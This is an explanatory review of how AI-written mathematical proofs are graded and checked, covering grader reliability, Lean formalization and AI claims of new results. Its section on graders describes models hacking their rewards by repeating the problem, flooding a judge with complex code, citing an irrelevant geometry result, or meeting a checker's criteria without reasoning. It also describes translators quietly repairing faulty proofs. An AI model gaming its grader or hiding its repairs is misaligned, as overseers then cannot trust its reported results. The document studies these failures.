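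Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader for SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter prover. They trained SU-01 first on problems with checkable answers, then on marks for whole proofs. When most attempts at a problem failed, they turned the failed proofs into exercises in which SU-01 had to criticise and repair its own work. SU-01 scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench in a single attempt and 70.2% when it could check and revise its proofs.

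Nvidia's much larger system for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), started from a 550-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one version to imitate proofs and gradings by a DeepSeek model, and another on marks, using DeepSeek's reward without the honesty term. They then ran all three models, each on its own, on 30 problems with repeated rounds of grading and revision. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the final proofs. Out of 210 points, the original model scored 162, the imitator 165 and the version trained on marks 180. The jury had no part in the training, so the gain is unlikely to be just a better fit to the training grader.

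### How models exploit their graders

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The model need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

The crudest ways to fool a grader involve no mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues' grader gave full marks to attempts that only repeated the problem, and a prover trained on those marks would have learned to produce more such attempts. Before grading, Li and colleagues' program replaced any reply that was highly repetitive or had stray formatting markers with a fixed fallback answer, so that the prover could not earn rewards by confusing the grader.

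This kind of exploitation has happened in training on other tasks. In *Gaia2* (2026), a study of models that act as digital assistants, an assistant learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the model judging them, which accepted wrong results. The researchers added a style check to the judge and saw no hacking in later runs.

A confident false claim is harder to filter out, because it looks like ordinary mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues found more than 15 solutions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often in proofs unrelated to geometry. The citations always came where the model seemed to be stuck. A grader that trusted them would reinforce this habit, though nobody has shown that training on proof marks caused it. DeepSeek's instructions close this loophole by denying a full score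 to any proof that cites a result without also proving it, but a proof that reasonably cites a known theorem may lose marks too.

Hidden gaps are the most worrying case because a grader that misses a gap will reward the proof as if it were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds a small artificial version of the problem. A correct answer must get a series of replacements right, but the checker tests only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to a wrong answer with the right ending. Because the researchers also know which answers are correct, they can distinguish a rise in reward from a rise in correctness and test whether occasional full audits correct the training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained on other reasoning tasks learned to meet a checker's criteria without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

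An experienced member of the *QED-Nano* team read a sample of the model's proofs, compared them with Gemini 3 Pro's marks, and found no clear reward hacking. Gemini was occasionally a little generous. The one large disagreement was over a solution to an IMO problem that relied on heavy calculation, in which the reviewer found an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team does not think the model was deliberately exploiting the grader, because other models often tried the same approach. But a long calculation that graders don't check closely would earn a reward whether or not the model intended to exploit them. The review also provides more evidence about Gemini's marking than about that of GPT-OSS-20B, the grader used to train the prover.

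Developers could also screen a judge model for weaknesses before using it in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes a way to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will learn to exploit during training.

### Can the grader keep up with the prover?

Moshkov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question, because official IMO graders marked their system's proofs. During the contest, two trained versions of the model each graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. The system accepted its proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave each of these proofs the full 7 points. It never accepted a proof of problem 3 or 6, and its best attempts at these earned 1 point each.

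The average marks were less accurate. Before the official results, the system's own graders gave its work about 32 points, and the jury of models from three other companies later arrived at about the same total. The official score was 30. All the excess came from problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. The error is small and comes from a single contest, but it suggests that using a grader from another company only partly protects against shared mistakes.

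The strict rule is also expensive. The researchers tested several rules on 300 proofs, mostly difficult ones, and treated the jury's verdicts as correct:

| Graders | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained on marks | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitator | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
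| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The model was trained on marks only for writing proofs, but it also became a stricter grader. It is not clearly a better grader, because it also rejected far more correct proofs. This hardly matters in a contest, where a rejected proof stays available for revision. Using such a strict rule for rewards would slow training, because most correct proofs would receive no reward. It could also bias the prover if the graders systematically rejected certain methods.

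The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that passed the strictest rule and a 6 to another. The last got 0 because its answer was wrong and had an explicit counterexample. All three versions of the model had given that proof full marks eight times out of eight, perhaps because they share a common origin. DeepSeek's method creates the same risk, since each new prover starts as a copy of the grader that will mark it.

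Graders have so far stayed reliable enough during training for provers to make real progress on olympiad problems. It is much less certain that they will on harder mathematics, where errors are subtler and fewer people can check the verdicts. The most direct test would be for experts to mark a fresh sample of accepted proofs after each round of training. If the share of proofs with errors rose while rewards kept improving, the prover would be learning to exploit the grader.

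## Formal proof as a check on informal verdicts

Two graders can miss the same error, even when they are models from different companies. Lean checks formal proofs rather than prose, so fluent writing can't make an empty argument pass. Researchers therefore use formal proofs to test informal verdicts. The test depends on an accurate translation, because Lean checks the formal version and not the original text.

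### The four combinations

A grader can accept or reject a proof, and an attempt to formalize it can succeed or fail.

| | Formalization succeeds | Formalization fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | The formal statement is true. The written proof is sound too if the formal one really follows it. | The grader may have missed a gap, or the translator or the library may not be good enough. |
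| **Grader rejects** | The formal statement is true, but the grader may still be right about the written proof. | The proof may be wrong, but the failure adds little evidence unless it comes with a specific error. |

Formalization often fails even for established mathematics. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to formalize a textbook on differential equations, a subject that Mathlib, Lean's main library, barely covers. The agent fully formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements. It did well on four chapters, but in the largest chapter, on Runge–Kutta methods, it fully or partly formalized only about a third of the statements. The difference is probably due more to how much theory the agent had to build than to mistakes in the book.

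A translator can also turn a true statement into a false one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under products and inverses but doesn't contain the identity. The translated statement is therefore false, and a correct proof of the original would fail to formalize.

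A successful formalization is also weaker evidence that the informal proof is sound than it looks, particularly when the translator is strong, because a model that is good at proving theorems can repair the unsound proofs it is given. Suppose half of a set of proofs of true theorems are sound, and a weak translator formalizes 50% of the sound proofs and, by repairing them, 10% of the unsound ones. A success then raises the probability that a proof is sound from 50% to 83%. If a stronger translator formalizes 95% of the sound proofs and repairs 90% of the unsound ones, a success raises the probability only to 51%.

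### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily a repair happens. Their theorem is that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

Their deliberately wrong proof relies on two false claims. The first is that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) = 1. The second is that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1, but x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the theorem follows.

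They gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. A Lean proof along these lines could be as short as this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
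```

The third line contains the factorization, which Lean checks by algebra. A faithful translation of the written proof would have put (x − 1)(x + 1)² there, and Lean would have rejected it. A grader would be right to fail the written proof, even though the theorem is true and has a formal proof.

Correct arguments can also change when they are formalized. To show that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A, Bastounis and colleagues first changed to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean version skipped that step and wrote the trace as the sum of the squares of A's entries. Both proofs work, but the formal one does not check the change of basis.

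In both cases the model was trying to write a proof that Lean would accept. Translators usually revise a formal proof until it compiles, using the informal proof only as a guide. If the informal proof is wrong, they can finish only by proving the theorem differently.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof by one of its models that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI also published Lean code, which it said formalizes the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found places where they differ.

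One is a lemma about functions F of two periodic variables. Let N be the operation that takes a certain fixed combination of F's two first derivatives. The lemma bounds the result of undoing N. If ‖F‖ᵣ stands for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, the two versions are

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

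The paper therefore uses four more derivatives of F than it controls in the result, and the Lean code uses five. The difference comes from how each proof sums the Fourier series of F, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has r bounded derivatives, the coefficient of wave k is at most about $1/|k|^r$. Undoing N can multiply that coefficient by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$, so each term is at most about $|k|^{m+1-r}$. With r = m + 4, this is $1/|k|^3$. The number of frequencies of size about s grows in proportion to s, so the terms add up roughly like the sum of $1/s^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result for the sum of $1/|k|^4$ instead, so it needs one more derivative.

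By this calculation the paper's bound looks correct, but Lean checked only a weaker one, so the written argument is the only proof of the paper's bound.

In the other example, the Lean proof differs more from the paper's. To show that two solutions with the same data are equal, the paper bounds an integral involving their difference in pressure, using only the size of their difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly the difference in velocity varies from place to place, and it can't be turned into the paper's bound. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier special case and makes up for it with an inequality involving an extra derivative. The model may have used the special case because it was easier to prove from scratch, though Bastounis and colleagues do not say so.

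The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help find the differences and checked them by hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI also said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen believes the Lean code describes a solution to the problem.

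Neither mismatch is a reason to doubt the theorem. People who formalize proofs also change bounds when a weaker one is enough or easier to prove. But OpenAI's description of the code could easily lead readers to think that Lean had checked the paper's lemmas, when it had not checked these two as written. The formal proof supports the theorem, provided that its final statement and definitions are right. The 166 pages still need refereeing, and referees can't treat the Lean code as proof that a particular lemma holds.

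### What the undecidability theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a text has a faithful translation. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, the author defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number n for which

$$p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. The author then sets $r_e=1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2=r_e^2+2r_e+1$.

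The remark is trivial when $r_e$ exists, but it is meaningless for a polynomial such as $x_1+x_2-n$, where $r_e$ is undefined. This polynomial has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1=n$ and $x_2=0$, so no suitable $n_e$ exists. A natural Lean translation still compiles, because Mathlib's operation for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets $n_e=0$ and $r_e=1$ and proves the identity for a number that the text never defined.

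By the theorem, when k is at least 9, no program can decide for every e whether $n_e$ exists. Such polynomials can encode computer programs, so the question includes whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could always tell whether a program stops on one given input would not be enough. It could test the inputs in turn until it found one on which the program ran forever, but if there were none, it would go on testing forever. Bastounis and colleagues extend the construction to still harder questions, and conclude that a translator that always gave either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

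This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text. It doesn't show that translators often make mistakes, or that any particular paper is impossible to translate. Similarly, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, yet automatic provers solve many problems. A translator could also return "unknown", or translate the remark as "if $n_e$ exists, then..." without settling whether it does. Most mathematical papers include attempted proofs that the objects they define exist, so the translator can formalize those too. The practical risk is a default value like the one that gave $n_e=0$, which a careful reader can catch by checking the definitions.

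### How often translated statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the two newer systems, listed last in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Some translations compiled but were rejected. The final column shows how many of these were actually wrong, as judged by people for the GPT-5.2 agent and by other models for the newer systems.

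| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with Lean and search | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

At least 27% of the GPT-5.2 agent's compiling translations were wrong. Across several versions of the agent, feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected.

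The newer models seem far more reliable, and most of the judge's rejections of their work were mistakes. But nobody checked the translations the judge accepted, so the true error rates are unknown. The reviewing models had missed about one error in six on translations labelled by people, and one of them, Opus 5.5, was reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training.

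*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that an automatic translator changed the meaning in some way in 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis. It gives the example of a continuous function on a compact set, which has a maximum only if the set is not empty, so a translation that leaves out this condition is false.

Other errors make a theorem easier to prove. Meek and colleagues' agent replaced a theorem about matrices of any size with seven theorems, one for each size from 1 to 7, and added conditions to several others. In the worst case, the added conditions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) found such a contradiction in a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that their model judge had passed as faithful. They now test for this by replacing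 the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the proof still compiles.

Mei and Douglas combine this test with model judges and with numerical checks at sample points. The table compares the combination with GPT-5.5 as the only judge:

| Test set | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong among accepted, combined | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
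| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| University and graduate problems | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined check accepts fewer wrong statements on all three sets, but it flags many more correct ones. The first set comes from the researchers' own project and includes deliberately altered statements, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary translations.

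Without careful human checks, such errors can accumulate on a large scale. In 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one of these books had been formalized, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked through it and could not find a single accurate formalization. This was one reader's judgement of one book, but two other Lean users they quote were also very critical.

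### Translating the argument as well

To check a written proof, the translator has to translate every step faithfully, as well as the theorem. The most relevant evidence comes from *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) had lost their meaning in translation, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). Often, in these incorrect steps, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that two matrices had mismatched sizes. The faithful version would not compile, and the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the mistake even though the system had instructions to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

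The translation was about ten times less reliable on incorrect steps, the ones a grader most needs to catch. If the translation corrects a student's mistake and the corrected version passes, the mistake goes unnoticed.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, try to prevent such repairs. Their system, Pistis, formalizes the proofs in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. One of the proofs shows that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Lean accepts a very short proof that compares the triangle with its mirror image. Euclid instead supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece of it equal to the other, and shows that a smaller triangle would have to equal the whole triangle.

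Mao and colleagues set out conditions that Pistis must meet to follow Euclid's version, as it is required to do. The system must divide the whole text into pieces that each make one claim, translate every claim and its assumptions faithfully, keep the claims in order, and have each cited result available before the step that uses it. People check how the system divides and translates the text, and a script checks the rest. When Pistis can't prove a step, it looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the opposite, so a failure can reveal something about the text. It found at least 52 gaps, including two places where the English translation cites the wrong result.

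Mao and colleagues regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They consider a perfectly faithful formal proof impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps in the text. Researchers must therefore decide how much change to allow. A prompt in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) defines two proofs as equivalent if they follow the same overall strategy and agree on the main intermediate claims. By that standard, the Navier–Stokes lemma with five derivatives might pass, but the pressure bound probably would not.

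Other systems also handle a proof one step at a time. *ProofFlow* (2025) turns each step into a separate lemma and records which earlier lemmas it depends on. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a model to check that the formal version of each step keeps the same objects, the same order of "for every" and "there is", and the same direction of implication. Both make a mismatch easier to find, but someone still has to judge whether the prose and the formal statement mean the same thing.

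### Using Lean to label informal proofs

Matching prose to Lean is easier when the same model writes both at once. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, use this to produce training data for graders that read only prose. They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps, each a sentence of prose with a matching piece of Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in.
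2. Lean checks the formal proof.
3. If the proof compiles, a second model confirms that the prose matches it. The researchers then label every step correct.
4. If it doesn't compile, the second model decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean syntax is at fault. It may repair the syntax once.
5. If the mathematics is at fault, the researchers label the steps before the first failure correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

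After filtering, they had 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation.

To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the unfiltered set without seeing how Lean had judged them. It gave a usable answer for 99, which show how often each of the four combinations occurred:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
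| **Opus 5 found no error** | 51 | 20 |
| **Opus 5 found an error** | 1 | 27 |

The two verdicts agreed on 79% of the proofs, for a kappa of 0.57. Almost all the disagreements were proofs that had failed in Lean but looked sound to Opus 5. A second check found that many of these proofs had failed because of misuse of Lean, such as applying a rule in the wrong direction, and the researchers removed those proofs. But in the two largest remaining categories, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps labeled incorrect to be sound. It may have missed real errors in some of them, but the "incorrect" labels are clearly less reliable than the "correct" ones.

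The researchers trained a grader with 4 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, on these labels. Its reward for each proof is

$$r=0.7\,R_{\text{step}}+0.3\,V,$$

where V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps it recognizes multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognizes. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the grader flags only the sixth, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 × 1/2, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. On a proof with both kinds of step, calling every step correct or every step incorrect makes $R_{\text{step}}$ zero. For a sound proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 only if the grader labels every step correct.

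For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solutions with short answers. The table also shows the best score by any of four commercial models:

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's own test | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
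| IMO-GradingBench, pass/fail | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench, first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are the best evidence, because those proofs and labels came from other sources. Human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The researchers did not train on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on proofs instead of short answers.

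The trained grader did less well at best-of-n selection. When choosing among 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

### Published proofs that people later formalized

For human proofs, a few well-known projects allow a comparison between what mathematicians believed and what a formal check later showed.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who after several years were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of its computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The project finished in 2014 and confirmed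 that the referees were right about the theorem. However, Hales and several colleagues had published a list of errors in the original proof in 2010, and the formal proof follows a reorganized version that Hales wrote for the purpose. The proof assistants therefore checked a different text from the one the referees had read.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He had lingering doubts because he thought nobody else had dared to check the details. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized the part that worried him in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze reported that the written proof was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions.

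In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a theorem about how far certain roughly efficient paths can stray from the shortest path in a negatively curved space. While formalizing the proof in Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel discovered that part of the argument did not work. He and Shchur published a correction, *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, with a new argument that Isabelle had checked. The theorem was true, but the referees had accepted a faulty proof. The failure to formalize that proof was informative because Gouëzel could trace it to a particular step.

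All three theorems turned out to be true, but three cases are very little evidence about published mathematics. Even if they were a random sample, finding no false theorems among three would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate as high as 63%. They are far from random, because formalizing a proof by hand can take years, so people choose important theorems that they expect to be true, and the author is often available to help. Projects that stall because of a missing library or a lack of time seldom lead to a paper. These effects make published proofs look more reliable than they are. Other effects make them look less reliable, since Hales and Scholze wanted formal proofs partly because ordinary checking had left some doubt, and a project that finds an error gets more attention than one that confirms a routine lemma.

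Small errors are probably undercounted too, because a team that finds one usually fixes it without reporting it. Mao and colleagues avoided some of this selection by formalizing three whole books of Euclid, but the gaps they counted include steps that any reader would easily fill in.

Models may soon allow a fairer test. Bastounis and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. With models that can translate proofs this well, researchers could pick ordinary papers at random, try to formalize each one, and count how many contain errors. They would have to record every repair the model made, because a strong model could fix a faulty paper and report only that the formalization succeeded.

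## Checking AI claims to new mathematics

A formal proof is good evidence that its theorem is true, but a mathematician who checks a model's claim to new mathematics has more to find out. There are four main questions:

- Is the proof correct?
- Does it prove the statement that people had in mind?
- Is the result new?
- Can other mathematicians follow the proof?

A claim can do well on some of these and badly on others. Olympiad graders rarely need to check whether a result is new or whether the problem is the right one, because the organisers chose the problem and already know a solution.

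### Ten problems that were not open

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

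The claim would have been wrong even if a perfect grader had passed all ten proofs. Weil's phrase "found solutions" could mean finding a paper or finding a proof, and most readers took it to mean a proof. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writes that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That understates the model's work, because an old paper can be hard to find when its terminology differs from the problem's. The mathematician Terence Tao sees literature search as one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics.

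The proof of a new theorem can also rely partly on existing ideas. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, which the press release said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, also criticises the citations and notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that citing scholarly work is important.

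Missing citations are unfair to the earlier authors and make a proof harder to check. If a referee knows that a step comes from a published paper, they can compare the two. Without the citation, they have to check the step as if it were new.

### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, with ten research-level questions from their own fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the setters are leading experts, and at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the setters solved them. This design avoids some of the difficulties of the Erdős claim. The setters fix the statement and know that it has a proof, so checkers can concentrate on whether the model's proof works. Checkers still need expert judgement, because a model may use a method that the setters never considered.

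OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions. In its own post, it called the submissions "proof attempts" and said that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* was less careful. It presented the outcome as five solutions and called the problems impossible, although the setters had already solved them. Even if five of the ten proofs were certainly correct, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on questions of this kind would run from 19% to 81%.

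Mathematicians reacted differently to the results, which Scientific American describes as lukewarm. Litt, a mathematician whom it quotes, had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. The commentator Kevin Barreto thought the models had struggled, but Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were in shock. Much of this disagreement is about what people expected, since a few valid solutions would probably have been out of reach some months earlier. OpenAI's internal model also differs from the public models, so a score for one is weak evidence of how well the others perform.

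The organisers called the round an experiment and said that they wanted feedback. They planned a second round with tighter controls.

### From ten problems to thousands

Ten questions are few enough for specialists to read every answer. Companies have since run models on much longer lists. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind researchers claimed AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. If the system had submitted one proof for each problem, a grader that wrongly passed 3% of the incorrect proofs would have accepted about ten of them, more than the number of correct proofs. Somebody also has to search the literature for each success, because a problem may be "open" only in Bloom's sense.

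A single famous result is easier to check because many people want to look at it. In the same month, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The GitHub user plby has since posted *Erdos90*, a formal Lean proof of the counterexample. Most results in a batch of hundreds are unlikely to get this much attention.

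### The release of 6 October

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones. It published the manuscripts on 6 October. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) gives the total as 722, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had put roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions to minor problems and some of the published solutions may be wrong.

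The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and, in another manuscript, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The second result is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, under which all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. It would still mean that the number of primes up to x never differs from the standard estimate by much more than $x^{7/8}$.

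About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization, according to repository figures in another Infobae article. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because OpenAI also counts other kinds of checking as verification. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formalization might contain errors.

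The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that the error had spread. A referee who took the construction as given might have found nothing wrong with either of the two dependent papers. It therefore makes sense to start checking a batch of related papers with the ones that the others rely on.

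The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate. Some of the revisions were minor, and after one day, outside readers had probably looked closely at only a minority of the manuscripts, if any. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

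### Who found the sign error

Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae's second article, relaying Scientific American, says that OpenAI withdrew the papers after experts detected a significant error. Fakti reports OpenAI's own account, that an internal audit found the problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* also says that OpenAI identified the error, but its source is Retraction Watch, which Fakti and the first Infobae article also used. These reports therefore do not independently confirm the company's account.

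Both versions could be true, since an outside reader might have noticed the error while the company was auditing, and "experts" could include OpenAI's own staff. None of these reports names the person who found the error. If the company's version is right, its audit caught a fatal error within a day of publication, so an audit before publication might have caught it too.

### A contribution, or work for other people?

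Mathematicians who welcomed the release pointed to the strength of the results. Roberts, in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one of the proofs: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the day of publication began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. On this view, publishing the proofs quickly lets others build on them and saves people from spending years on problems a model has already solved.

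Critics objected mainly to the way OpenAI published the results. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Townsend thought OpenAI should have started with the manuscripts that Lean had checked. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

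Referees report spending eight to ten hours on an average paper. At that rate, checking all 722 manuscripts in the release once would take roughly 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. The true figure could be much higher, because many of the manuscripts are hard to read and claim solutions to difficult problems. OpenAI estimated the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

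The release could both contribute to mathematics and shift work onto readers. Its value depends on how many of the proofs are correct, but readers have to check them either way. Formal proofs reduce this work for the results that have them, provided that the formal statements are right. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, which would pay for some of the remaining checking.

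### Good writing and bad writing

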